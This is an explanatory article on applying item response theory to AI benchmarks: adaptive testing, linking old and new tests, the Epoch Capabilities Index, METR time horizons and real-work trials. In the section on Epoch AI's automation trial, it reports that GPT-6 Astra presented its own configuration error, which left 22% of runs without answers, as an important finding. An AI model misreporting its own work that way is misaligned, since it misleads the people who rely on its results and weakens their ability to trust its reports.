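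### Discrimination and guessing

Some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model gives each item a second number, its discrimination, a:

p = 1 / ( 1 + exp(−a(θ − b)) )

A model whose ability is 1 above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if the item's discrimination is 2, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5. For a model 1 below the difficulty, the chances are 12% and 38%.

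The two versions define ability differently. Under the one-parameter version, only the number of right answers matters. Under the two-parameter version, answers to items with high discrimination count for more, so two language models with the same accuracy can have different abilities. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations measure, warns that evaluators can mislead readers if they don't say which meaning of "capability" they are using. Neither version gives extra credit for solving harder items, so when two language models take the same test, the items' difficulties don't affect which one ranks higher.

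Real items differ in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each one. But the simpler model may still rank language models well. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted the results better, but its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.995 with those from the simpler model.

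A three-parameter model also allows for guessing:

p = c + (1 − c) / ( 1 + exp(−a(θ − b)) )

The new number, c, is the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right.

### Why harder isn't always better

An evaluator who wants a precise estimate of ability needs items whose results depend strongly on ability. Suppose a model takes n items of the same difficulty. The standard error of its accuracy is √( p(1 − p) / n ), the formula that evaluators use for any benchmark score. To convert this into a standard error of ability, we need to know how fast accuracy rises with ability. In the one-parameter model, the slope of the curve is p(1 − p). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

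SE(θ) = 1 / √( n × p(1 − p) )

An item's information is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. It is highest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of success, and approaches zero when success or failure is almost certain. When items differ in difficulty, evaluators add up their information and divide one by the square root of the total to get the standard error of the model's estimated ability.

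The table shows how precisely 100 items of each difficulty would measure a model of ability 2. The last column uses the three-parameter model with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

| Item difficulty | Accuracy without guessing | Information per item | Standard error of ability | Standard error with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
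| 3 | 27% | 0.197 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2% | 0.018 | 0.75 | 3.3 |

Replacing items of difficulty 0 with items of difficulty 3 makes the estimate more precise, but replacing them with items of difficulty 6 makes it much less precise. It would take about 1,400 items of difficulty 6 to measure this model as precisely as with 100 items of difficulty 2.

Without guessing, items that are far too easy are as uninformative as items that are far too hard. A model of ability 4 would score 98% on items of difficulty 0, and the standard error would again be 0.75. Guessing makes hard items even less informative, because most of the right answers on items of difficulty 6 would be lucky guesses.

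In the earlier example, evaluators kept the 100 easy items and added 100 of difficulty 3. The model's accuracy fell from 88% to 57%, but the longer test measured its ability more precisely, reducing the standard error of the estimate from 0.31 to 0.18.

### Adaptive testing

Which items are most informative depends on the model's ability, which the evaluator is trying to measure. Adaptive testing solves this by choosing items one at a time. A program starts with a guess at the model's ability and picks the item that would be most informative if the guess were right. After each answer, it updates the estimate and picks the next item. A right answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough.

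In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²p(1 − p), so doubling the discrimination makes an item four times as informative. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 takes at least 45 perfectly chosen items with a discrimination of 1, or at least 12 with a discrimination of 2. An adaptive test can therefore be very short if the item bank contains enough items with high discrimination, but it relies heavily on accurate discrimination estimates.

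### Fluid Benchmarking

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues applied adaptive testing to language models during training. They used the results of 102 other models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They then tested six models, each at 61 to 94 points during training, using a separate ability scale for each benchmark.

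The paper compares its method with two simpler ones. Both select items at random, but the first calculates accuracy and the second estimates ability. Including the second shows how much of the benefit comes from the ability scale and how much from the choice of items.

To check whether the results held beyond one benchmark, they used a model's rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar skill. The "rank error" in the table is the average difference between the two ranks. "Fluctuation" is the total up-and-down movement of a model's score during training, divided by the score's overall change. A score that rose smoothly would have a fluctuation of about 1.

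| Method | Rank error, 10 items | 50 items | 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | 50 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Ability, random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Ability, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

With 10 items, estimating ability instead of accuracy reduced the rank error from 20.0 to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it further, to 10.1. With 500 items, all three methods predicted ranks about equally well, but the adaptive test fluctuated half as much as the others.

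Hofmann and colleagues report that on MMLU their method beat random selection on both measures with one fiftieth of the items. The averages over all six benchmarks suggest a smaller, tenfold reduction, since 50 adaptive items predicted ranks about as well as 500 random ones and gave results that fluctuated less.

The method also delayed saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed about the same, while its estimated ability kept rising. The adaptive test had switched to harder items, on which the model was still improving. The method can only work while a benchmark has sound items close to the model's ability. Most of the models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters, and HellaSwag would have far fewer useful items for today's frontier models.

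### Testing more than 3,000 models

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, tried adaptive testing on finished models. They took the results of more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They used 90% of the models to estimate the item parameters of a three-parameter model and tested the method on the rest. They first removed items that provided little information, such as those that over 95% of models solved. At each step, the program chose at random among the five most informative items. It stopped once the standard error was low enough, but always gave between 30 and 500 items.

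The errors in the table are the average distances between the estimates of each model's ability and accuracy and their values on the full set of items. They are for the strictest stopping rule, except in the last two columns, which give the errors for 100 random items.

| Benchmark | Adaptive items | Ability error | Accuracy error (points) | Ability error, 100 random items | Accuracy error, 100 random items |
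|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 2.0 | 0.240 | 2.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 2.3 | 0.103 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 4.8 | 0.167 | 4.9 |

Adaptive testing used 41 HellaSwag items instead of 5,600, but a random sample of 100 would also cut the testing by more than 98%. Adaptive testing clearly did better than that sample on HellaSwag, but on WinoGrande it needed 70 items to do about as well as 100 random ones. Accuracy errors of 2 to 5 points are also too large to rank frontier models that are only a point or two apart.

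Ability and accuracy correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Ranking by ability instead of accuracy moved 23% of the models by more than ten places on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag, but ten places is a small move on a list of more than 3,000. Still, two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because the first got more of its right answers on items with high discrimination, which also tended to be harder.

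Some evidence suggests that ranking models by ability is better than ranking them by accuracy. When Li and colleagues split WinoGrande into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.981 by ability and 0.943 by accuracy. The rankings from MMLU's college and high-school chemistry questions had a correlation of 0.904 by ability but only 0.439 by accuracy. On HellaSwag, though, the rankings from the split test agreed about equally well by either measure.

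Adaptive testing also works for coding tasks, at least when agents differ widely. Bulut found that ability estimates based on 25 well-chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks correlated at 0.98 with those based on all 500. The agents' scores ranged from 0.4% to 79.2%, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. With 25 tasks, the standard error is about 0.4 at best, compared with 0.14 on the full test, so it would be hard to separate agents near the top using the short version.

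The savings also don't account for the model runs needed for calibration. Balkır and colleagues ranked models on tasks such as summarising and translating with 2% of the items, but they first had to run other models on every item. They estimate that the savings make up for this after about 70 model evaluations. Someone who wants to compare three models once would be better off with a random sample of items, unless the items have already been calibrated.

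### Too few test takers

Examiners often calibrate school tests using answers from thousands of students, but AI benchmarks have many items and few models to answer them. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025), for example, used item response theory (IRT) to judge the quality of items in 11 benchmarks from the answers of only 12 models.

Estimating an item's difficulty precisely requires answers from many models. The formula for item information, p(1 − p), also measures how much one model's answer reveals about an item's difficulty. Even if we knew every model's ability exactly, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be at least 2/√N with N models, which is 0.58 with 12 models, 0.20 with 102 and 0.06 with 1,000. Testing the same models on more items doesn't lower this minimum. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that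 adding items mainly improved the ability estimates, whereas adding models improved the item estimates.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The traditional estimation methods sometimes failed when there were many items, and the faster ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

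Discrimination estimates are especially vulnerable to chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Picking the highest estimates partly selects items that looked good by luck, just as adversarial filtering partly selects questions that models missed by bad luck. If an item's true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, its information is only about 8% of what the evaluator calculates, and a test made of such items has a standard error more than three times the reported one.

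Evaluators can partly remedy this by assuming in advance that extreme discriminations are unlikely, which pulls the estimates towards ordinary values. With this assumption, the items kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. Evaluators can also use the one-parameter model, which has only one number per item to estimate, or simulate data from their own fitted model and check whether they can recover the known difficulties. Bulut ran this simulation for leaderboards with 27 or 54 runs, and the recovered difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. This suggests that the samples were large enough, but the simulated agents followed the one-parameter model exactly, which real agents may not.

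### Using answer probabilities

Takayama and Shimizu propose getting more information from each language model. On a multiple-choice question, some systems report the probability that the model gives to each option. Ordinary scoring marks a model correct whether it gives the right option 55% or 95%. Takayama and Shimizu instead enter the probability of the right option into the two-parameter model as a score between 0 and 1, and combine it with right and wrong answers from language models whose probabilities aren't available.

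In their simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models with right and wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right and wrong answers. But the simulations assumed that probabilities vary less between attempts than right and wrong answers do, and that both have the same average. Adding models with right and wrong answers to a group with probabilities could make the item estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier right and wrong answers equal weight.

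Real data don't quite fit the second assumption. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results for 6,544 model entries from two leaderboards, one that recorded probabilities and one that recorded right and wrong answers. For the 22 models on both, ability estimates tended to be higher when they were based on right and wrong answers. If a model gives the right option a 60% probability on every question and always chooses the likeliest option, its probability score is 0.6 but its accuracy is 100%. This appears to explain much of the difference, though the two leaderboards also used different prompts.

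The 2026 proposal can enlarge the calibration group with older or open models, but it adds little direct information about frontier models, the ones evaluators most want to compare. Many commercial systems don't reveal the probabilities they assign to the answer options, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability for each option at the start.

### Models that share training data

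A leaderboard with thousands of models may contain much less information than its size suggests, because many entries are modified versions of the same few models or were trained on the same data, and so tend to make the same mistakes. IRT assumes that, once we account for ability, different models' errors on a given item are unrelated. If 3,000 entries consist of 100 families of 30 near-copies, the item estimates may be only about as reliable as estimates from 100 models, but the standard error is calculated as if all 3,000 were independent.

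Takayama and Shimizu found signs of such families in MMLU's questions on high-school government and politics. When they plotted ability against the average probability of a right answer, models derived from those of the French company Mistral mostly formed a separate band. Asking one model the same question many times doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces the noise in that model's results without adding an independent test taker.

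Evaluators can check how much this matters by leaving a whole model family out of the calibration. Li and colleagues calibrated a science test without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family, then used it to measure those models. The item estimates still worked, but the average error in accuracy rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. They also calibrated the test on models released before May 2024 and used it to measure later ones. The estimates again worked less well, with the error in ability rising from 0.084 to 0.126.

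These checks also bear on a disagreement about what difficulty means. In theory, the Rasch model lets evaluators estimate an item's difficulty from any group of test takers, as long as the same items are relatively hard for all models. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) objects that IRT estimates depend on the group that took the test and can't predict results on items outside the calibration. A new kind of model can change which items are relatively hard, as reasoning models may have done with HLE's reasoning and knowledge questions.

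### Several skills on one scale

The most serious problem with adding harder items is that they may test a different skill. Suppose the model in the earlier example has an ability of 2 in the skill that the easy items test, but only 1 in the skill that the hard items test. It scores 12% on the hard items instead of 27%, and 50% on the whole test. An evaluator who assumes a single scale will estimate its ability as 1.5. This estimate is lower than 2 only because the mix of items changed, and calibration was supposed to prevent that. Hard items are likely to test a different skill when evaluators choose them because models fail them, since such items tend to draw on skills that models lack.

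*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) points out that an analysis that gives each model a single ability can't detect when that ability combines separate skills. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for factors in their eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' results and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful, so no single number could represent both skills.

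The usual response is to keep a separate scale for each benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues found that this worked better than a single scale for all six benchmarks, and better than a more complicated model with several abilities per benchmark. But one benchmark can still mix several skills.

AI evaluators can check whether a single difficulty scale fits in a way that school examiners can't. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier attempts, so evaluators can measure its chance of success on each item directly. If one model does better than another on some items and worse on others, by more than chance would explain, a single scale can't describe them both. Passing this check doesn't prove that the scale measures the intended skill, because a test of memorised answers could pass too.

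### Wrong keys and items that no model solves

A question with a wrong answer key can look extremely hard. Strong language models often do no better on it than weak ones, so the two-parameter model gives it a low discrimination and an adaptive test rarely chooses it. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100 randomly chosen MMLU questions included an average of 0.75 that an earlier audit had marked as mislabelled, compared with 0.01 among 100 chosen adaptively. However, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that a sound question can also fit poorly with the rest of a test because it measures a different skill.

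Calibration can't determine the difficulty of items that no calibration model has solved. In Bulut's data, all 166 runs failed 27 of the 500 tasks. These results alone can't show which of the 27 are faulty or which of the others are hardest, so they all get the same maximum difficulty. A model stronger than all the calibration models will soon start to solve these items, and the test will then measure it poorly. Evaluators have to add results from stronger models, estimate the difficulties again, and link the new estimates to the old scale.

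## How can scores on an old test and a harder new one be put on one scale?

If one model scores 90% on an old test and a newer model scores 50% on a harder one, those scores alone don't show which model is better. Evaluators can link the tests, putting both on one scale, by using questions that appear in both or models that took both. They can also estimate difficulty without the models' answers, for example from how long each task takes a person.

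### Linking through shared items

If evaluators calibrate an old test on 2024 models and a harder one on 2026 models, and set zero at each group's average ability, zero on the new scale stands for a higher ability than zero on the old one. They can use items that appear in both tests to measure the gap between the two zero points.

| Shared item | Difficulty, old scale | Difficulty, new scale | Difference |
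|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 1.8 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The average difference is 2.1, so evaluators add 2.1 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. A model with an ability of 0.5 on the new scale has an ability of 2.6 on the old one. Under the two-parameter model, the units can differ in size, so evaluators may also have to stretch or shrink the new scale.

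This goes wrong if shared items leak into training data between the two calibrations, which is a risk when the items come from an old public test. If the newer models have memorised item C, its difficulty on the new scale might be −1.6 instead of 0.4. The average difference then rises to 2.8, and every model on the new scale looks 0.7 more able than it is. The median difference is still 2.1, so using the median protects against one bad item. But if all three items leaked, their differences could still agree, and nothing in the table would look wrong.

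### Linking through shared test takers

Two tests that share no items can still be linked if some models took both. In the next example, all items within a test are equally difficult, and items on the old test have a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on old test | Ability | Score on new test | Implied difficulty of new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 2 | 27% | 3 |
| B | 73% | 1 | 12% | 3 |

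Both models' scores give the new test a difficulty of 3. If a third model takes only the new test and scores 62%, its ability is 3.5, and we would expect it to score 97% on the old test.

With real scores, the estimated difference in difficulty depends on the model used. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, while GPT-4-Turbo scored about 86% and about 64%. By the same calculation, MMLU-Pro is 1.0 harder than MMLU based on GPT-4o's scores and 1.2 harder based on GPT-4-Turbo's. Both tests have too many questions for chance to explain the difference between these estimates. The new questions may separate models more sharply, or they may draw on a skill in which GPT-4o had a larger lead. Linking the tests through many models averages out such differences and shows how large they are.

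The linking models' scores also need to be far from 0% and 100% on both tests. If a model gets 27 of 100 new questions right, evaluators can estimate the new test's difficulty to within about 0.4. If it gets only one right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the test's difficulty could be anywhere from 2.9 to 6.3 above the model's ability. The first models tested on HLE were in roughly this position. Evaluators can link the two tests through one of intermediate difficulty, but each link adds error. If each link has a standard error of 0.2, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.4.

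A model used to link two tests must also take both under the same conditions. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied so much with its memory and reasoning settings that the choice of settings could greatly change how that benchmark links to others.

Adversarial filtering also makes the link between the tests depend on which model is used to link them. In the earlier example of a filtered pool, the adversary scored 39% on a fresh try and an equally able model scored 72.5%. Linking through the adversary would make the filtered test look 1.4 logits harder than linking through the other model, and every later model that took it would look 1.4 logits more able.

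### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, links many benchmarks through shared test takers. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) follows the approach of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. The index uses the two-parameter model but treats each benchmark as an item and replaces right and wrong answers with scores between 0 and 1, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A benchmark's difficulty is the ECI at which a model's expected score is 50%, and its slope corresponds to an item's discrimination.

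Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* points out that two models can be compared even if they never took the same benchmark. An old model may have scores only on easy benchmarks and a new one only on hard ones, as long as models in between took some of each. To widen the range of difficulty, Epoch AI added older benchmarks with scores reported by developers. Because developers may report only their best results, Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards.

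Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can be useful over very different ranges. WeirdML and the first version of ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures. The last two come from applying its formula to the scores that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had in November 2026.

| ECI | Expected score, WeirdML | Expected score, ARC-AGI |
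|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.7% |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 better than WeirdML does, but it no longer separates the two leading models. Those two would still score about 4 points apart on WeirdML, and they would score 25 points apart on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty of 170. The index therefore needs new, harder benchmarks to measure the best models precisely, though old ones still help keep scores on one scale. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

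### How certain the index is

Epoch AI uses a Bayesian method to estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, which produces a range of plausible values for each. A model's ECI is the average of its range, and Epoch AI reports a 90% interval around it. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

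The method also allows real scores to differ from the curve. Each benchmark has its own amount of noise, which is largest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. If the typical deviation is 10 points at 50%, it is 6 points at 90%. The index counts as noise both luck and a model's special skill at one kind of benchmark.

Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian method in autumn 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, which is 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% over Claude Fable 5.1.

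These probabilities suggest how precise the index is. In October, GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1. If that gap still held in November and the uncertainty followed a bell curve, a probability of 99% would imply a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference. A one-point lead would then be weak evidence that one model is better than another. But the probabilities depend on the assumptions of the statistical model used to calculate them, and they don't account for developers possibly tuning their models to the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far those models trail.

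### What the overall score hides

The table shows how the top of the index changed in autumn 2026. The first column comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the second from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and the third from Bogaart and colleagues.

| Model | When Astra took the lead | October 23 | November 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not yet released | not yet released | 174 |
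| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 169 | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not listed | 169 | not listed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not listed | 168 | not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 | not listed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not listed | 166 | not listed |

GPT-6 Astra gained 3 points and Fable 5.1 gained 2 between the first two columns. Scores can rise like this even if the models don't change, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Comparing Astra's original 166 with Fable 5.2's 174 would give Fable 5.2 a lead of 8 points instead of 5, so scores from different dates should be compared using the same fit.

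Epoch AI also calculates scores for single subjects. When Astra scored 166 overall, it scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The mathematics score means that its results in that subject matched those expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. Fable 5.1 was 2 points behind Astra overall but scored 167 in software engineering, 3 points more than Astra. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to write code, and a different mix of benchmarks could have reversed the order of the two models.

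A weakness of subject scores is that they come from fewer results. Epoch AI gives a model a subject score if it scored between 5% and 95% on as few as two benchmarks in that subject. Astra and Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on the cybersecurity version of the index in October, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores in that version come from only a few tests.

Adding people to the scale makes the problem worse. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent extension with human baselines, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. One difficulty value can't describe such a benchmark for both groups, so the extension estimates four abilities for each test taker.

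According to Epoch AI, the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these intervals comes from modelling assumptions, as with IQ. Both can be true. On any one benchmark, a 5-point gain always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor (about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI), but that doesn't make equal gains equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

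### Difficulty as human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests each AI agent on tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's successes and failures. The task length at which the curve crosses a 50% success rate is the agent's 50% time horizon. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

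The curve resembles the one in item response theory, but a task's difficulty is measured by how long people take to do it. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours, meaning it succeeds on half of four-hour tasks, and each doubling of a task's length multiplies its odds of success by 0.55. It would succeed on 35% of eight-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour ones, and its 80% horizon would be about 48 minutes.

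emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original study, explains how METR timed people. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. People who gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time after eight hours don't count towards it. Dropping the slowest people probably makes some long tasks look shorter than they are.

The study's main finding was that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, a 1,500-fold increase, or between ten and eleven doublings in six years.

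A score in hours is easier to understand than an ECI score of 169, and new tasks don't shift the difficulty of old ones. But METR still needs tasks that the best agents fail. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. After the change, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times, but METR still considered the interval very wide.

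METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If an agent solves most of the 31 longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where the agent's success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a mistake with regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Fixing the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on older ones.

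This also makes it hard to check the ECI against METR's time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's horizon. If that were still true, Claude Fable 5.2's horizon would be about twice GPT-6 Astra's, but METR's current tasks can't reliably measure a difference at that level.

### Difficulty as rated demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive difficulty from what a question requires. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields, each with levels from 0 to 5+. GPT-4o then rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success.

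A question can therefore require difficult reasoning but only easy knowledge, or the reverse, and a single difficulty score would not show which. Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would answer a given question correctly. It was right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o. That figure should be compared with how often the model succeeds, because if a model answers 75% of questions correctly, a program that always predicts success will be right 75% of the time.

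Ratings can place a question on the scale before any model has solved it, which calibration from models' answers can't do. But ratings depend on the rater, and GPT-4o might underrate a problem whose difficulty it doesn't notice. Two questions can also both get the top rating, 5 or more, even if one is far harder. The models in the study came out before today's frontier models, so its results don't show whether the 20 benchmarks contain enough highly demanding questions to separate the current leaders.

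### Predicting scores on harder questions

If two sets of questions belong on one scale, a model's answers to the easy set should predict its score on the hard one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. A scaling law describes how a model's performance grows with the computing power used to train it. Developers use such laws to decide how to train a large model based on results from small, cheap ones.

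Traditional methods fit a separate curve for each combination of model and benchmark. Truong and colleagues instead fit one relationship for each model's ability, which rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. The model's chance of solving an item can then be calculated from its ability and the item's known difficulty. If ten times the computing power raises ability by 0.5, a hundred times raises it by 1. For a model that starts 1 below an item's difficulty, that hundredfold increase would raise the chance of solving the item from 27% to 50%.

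The researchers used 6,612 saved versions of small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 different mixtures of data. They used five of the mixtures to calibrate 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. For the other 20, they estimated each model's ability from 50 questions per benchmark, then predicted which mixture would work best at the largest size. Their preferred version used the probability that a model gave to the correct option, rather than whether its answer was right or wrong.

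This version roughly matched the best traditional method on three benchmarks and beat it on four. It showed no useful trend on the other three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions having nearly the same difficulty and discrimination, which left little information for telling models apart.

They then split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half. Abilities estimated from the easy half alone predicted, with low error, how scores grew on the hard half. Abilities estimated from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, also predicted scores on the harder ARC Challenge.

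In a smaller experiment, Truong and colleagues used repeated attempts by 12 models at 120 questions. A model that solves a question on 10% of its tries has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. They could predict success over many attempts at a hard set, such as AIME 2025, from results on an easy one, such as AIME 2024. They call this experiment preliminary, and they left out questions that models almost never solved.

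These results are good evidence that one scale can cover easy and moderately hard questions about the same skill. They don't show that evaluators can forecast scores on a completely new test, because the researchers knew how difficult the hard questions were from other models' answers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs such answers for calibration and that difficulties may not carry over to different test conditions.

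### What the scale predicts about real work

Epoch AI has tested whether high scores carry over to its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt per task without human help.

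*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow.

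In November, Epoch AI repeated the trial with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard.

Work that meets 65% of the requirements can be far from acceptable. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 1.3% of the time. With a 90% chance for each requirement, it would meet all ten 35% of the time, and with a 98% chance, 82% of the time. Success on whole tasks could therefore rise quickly after a period of no apparent change. This has already happened with basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues removed from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.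 Removing chart-making makes the remaining set of tasks harder, so the average score understates the models' progress.

The trial can't show whether the index ranks models correctly for office work. On the index, GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. The two models roughly tied in the trial, but its 11 tasks are too few to detect a modest difference. The trial also covers only one research organisation's work, judged by that organisation's own standards.

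Results are similar on freelance projects, which cover a wider variety of work. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI agent's work with a professional's and count a project as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports automation rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. These percentages count whole projects, so they aren't comparable with the 65% in Epoch AI's trial.

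To predict performance on real work from an ECI score, evaluators would have to place work tasks on the scale as they do benchmarks and know the tasks' slope. Suppose a model with an ECI of 169 meets 65% of the tasks' requirements. If the tasks had ARC-AGI's slope, meeting 95% would take another 11 ECI points, about twice Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra. With WeirdML's slope, it would take 29.

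## What can easy questions still show once models solve nearly all of them?

Easy questions can still show how reliable a model is if evaluators ask each one several times and give credit only when the model answers it correctly repeatedly. Evaluators can also compare how models reached their correct answers, since stronger models may work differently from weaker ones, but they still need harder questions to find out whether this comparison works.

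### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a reliability test on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 simple prompts, more than half of which include pictures. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the details but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools.

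A model's pass@1 is its chance of success on a single try. Its pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds, and its pass^4 is the chance that all four do. If c of the six answers to a prompt are right, the estimate is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

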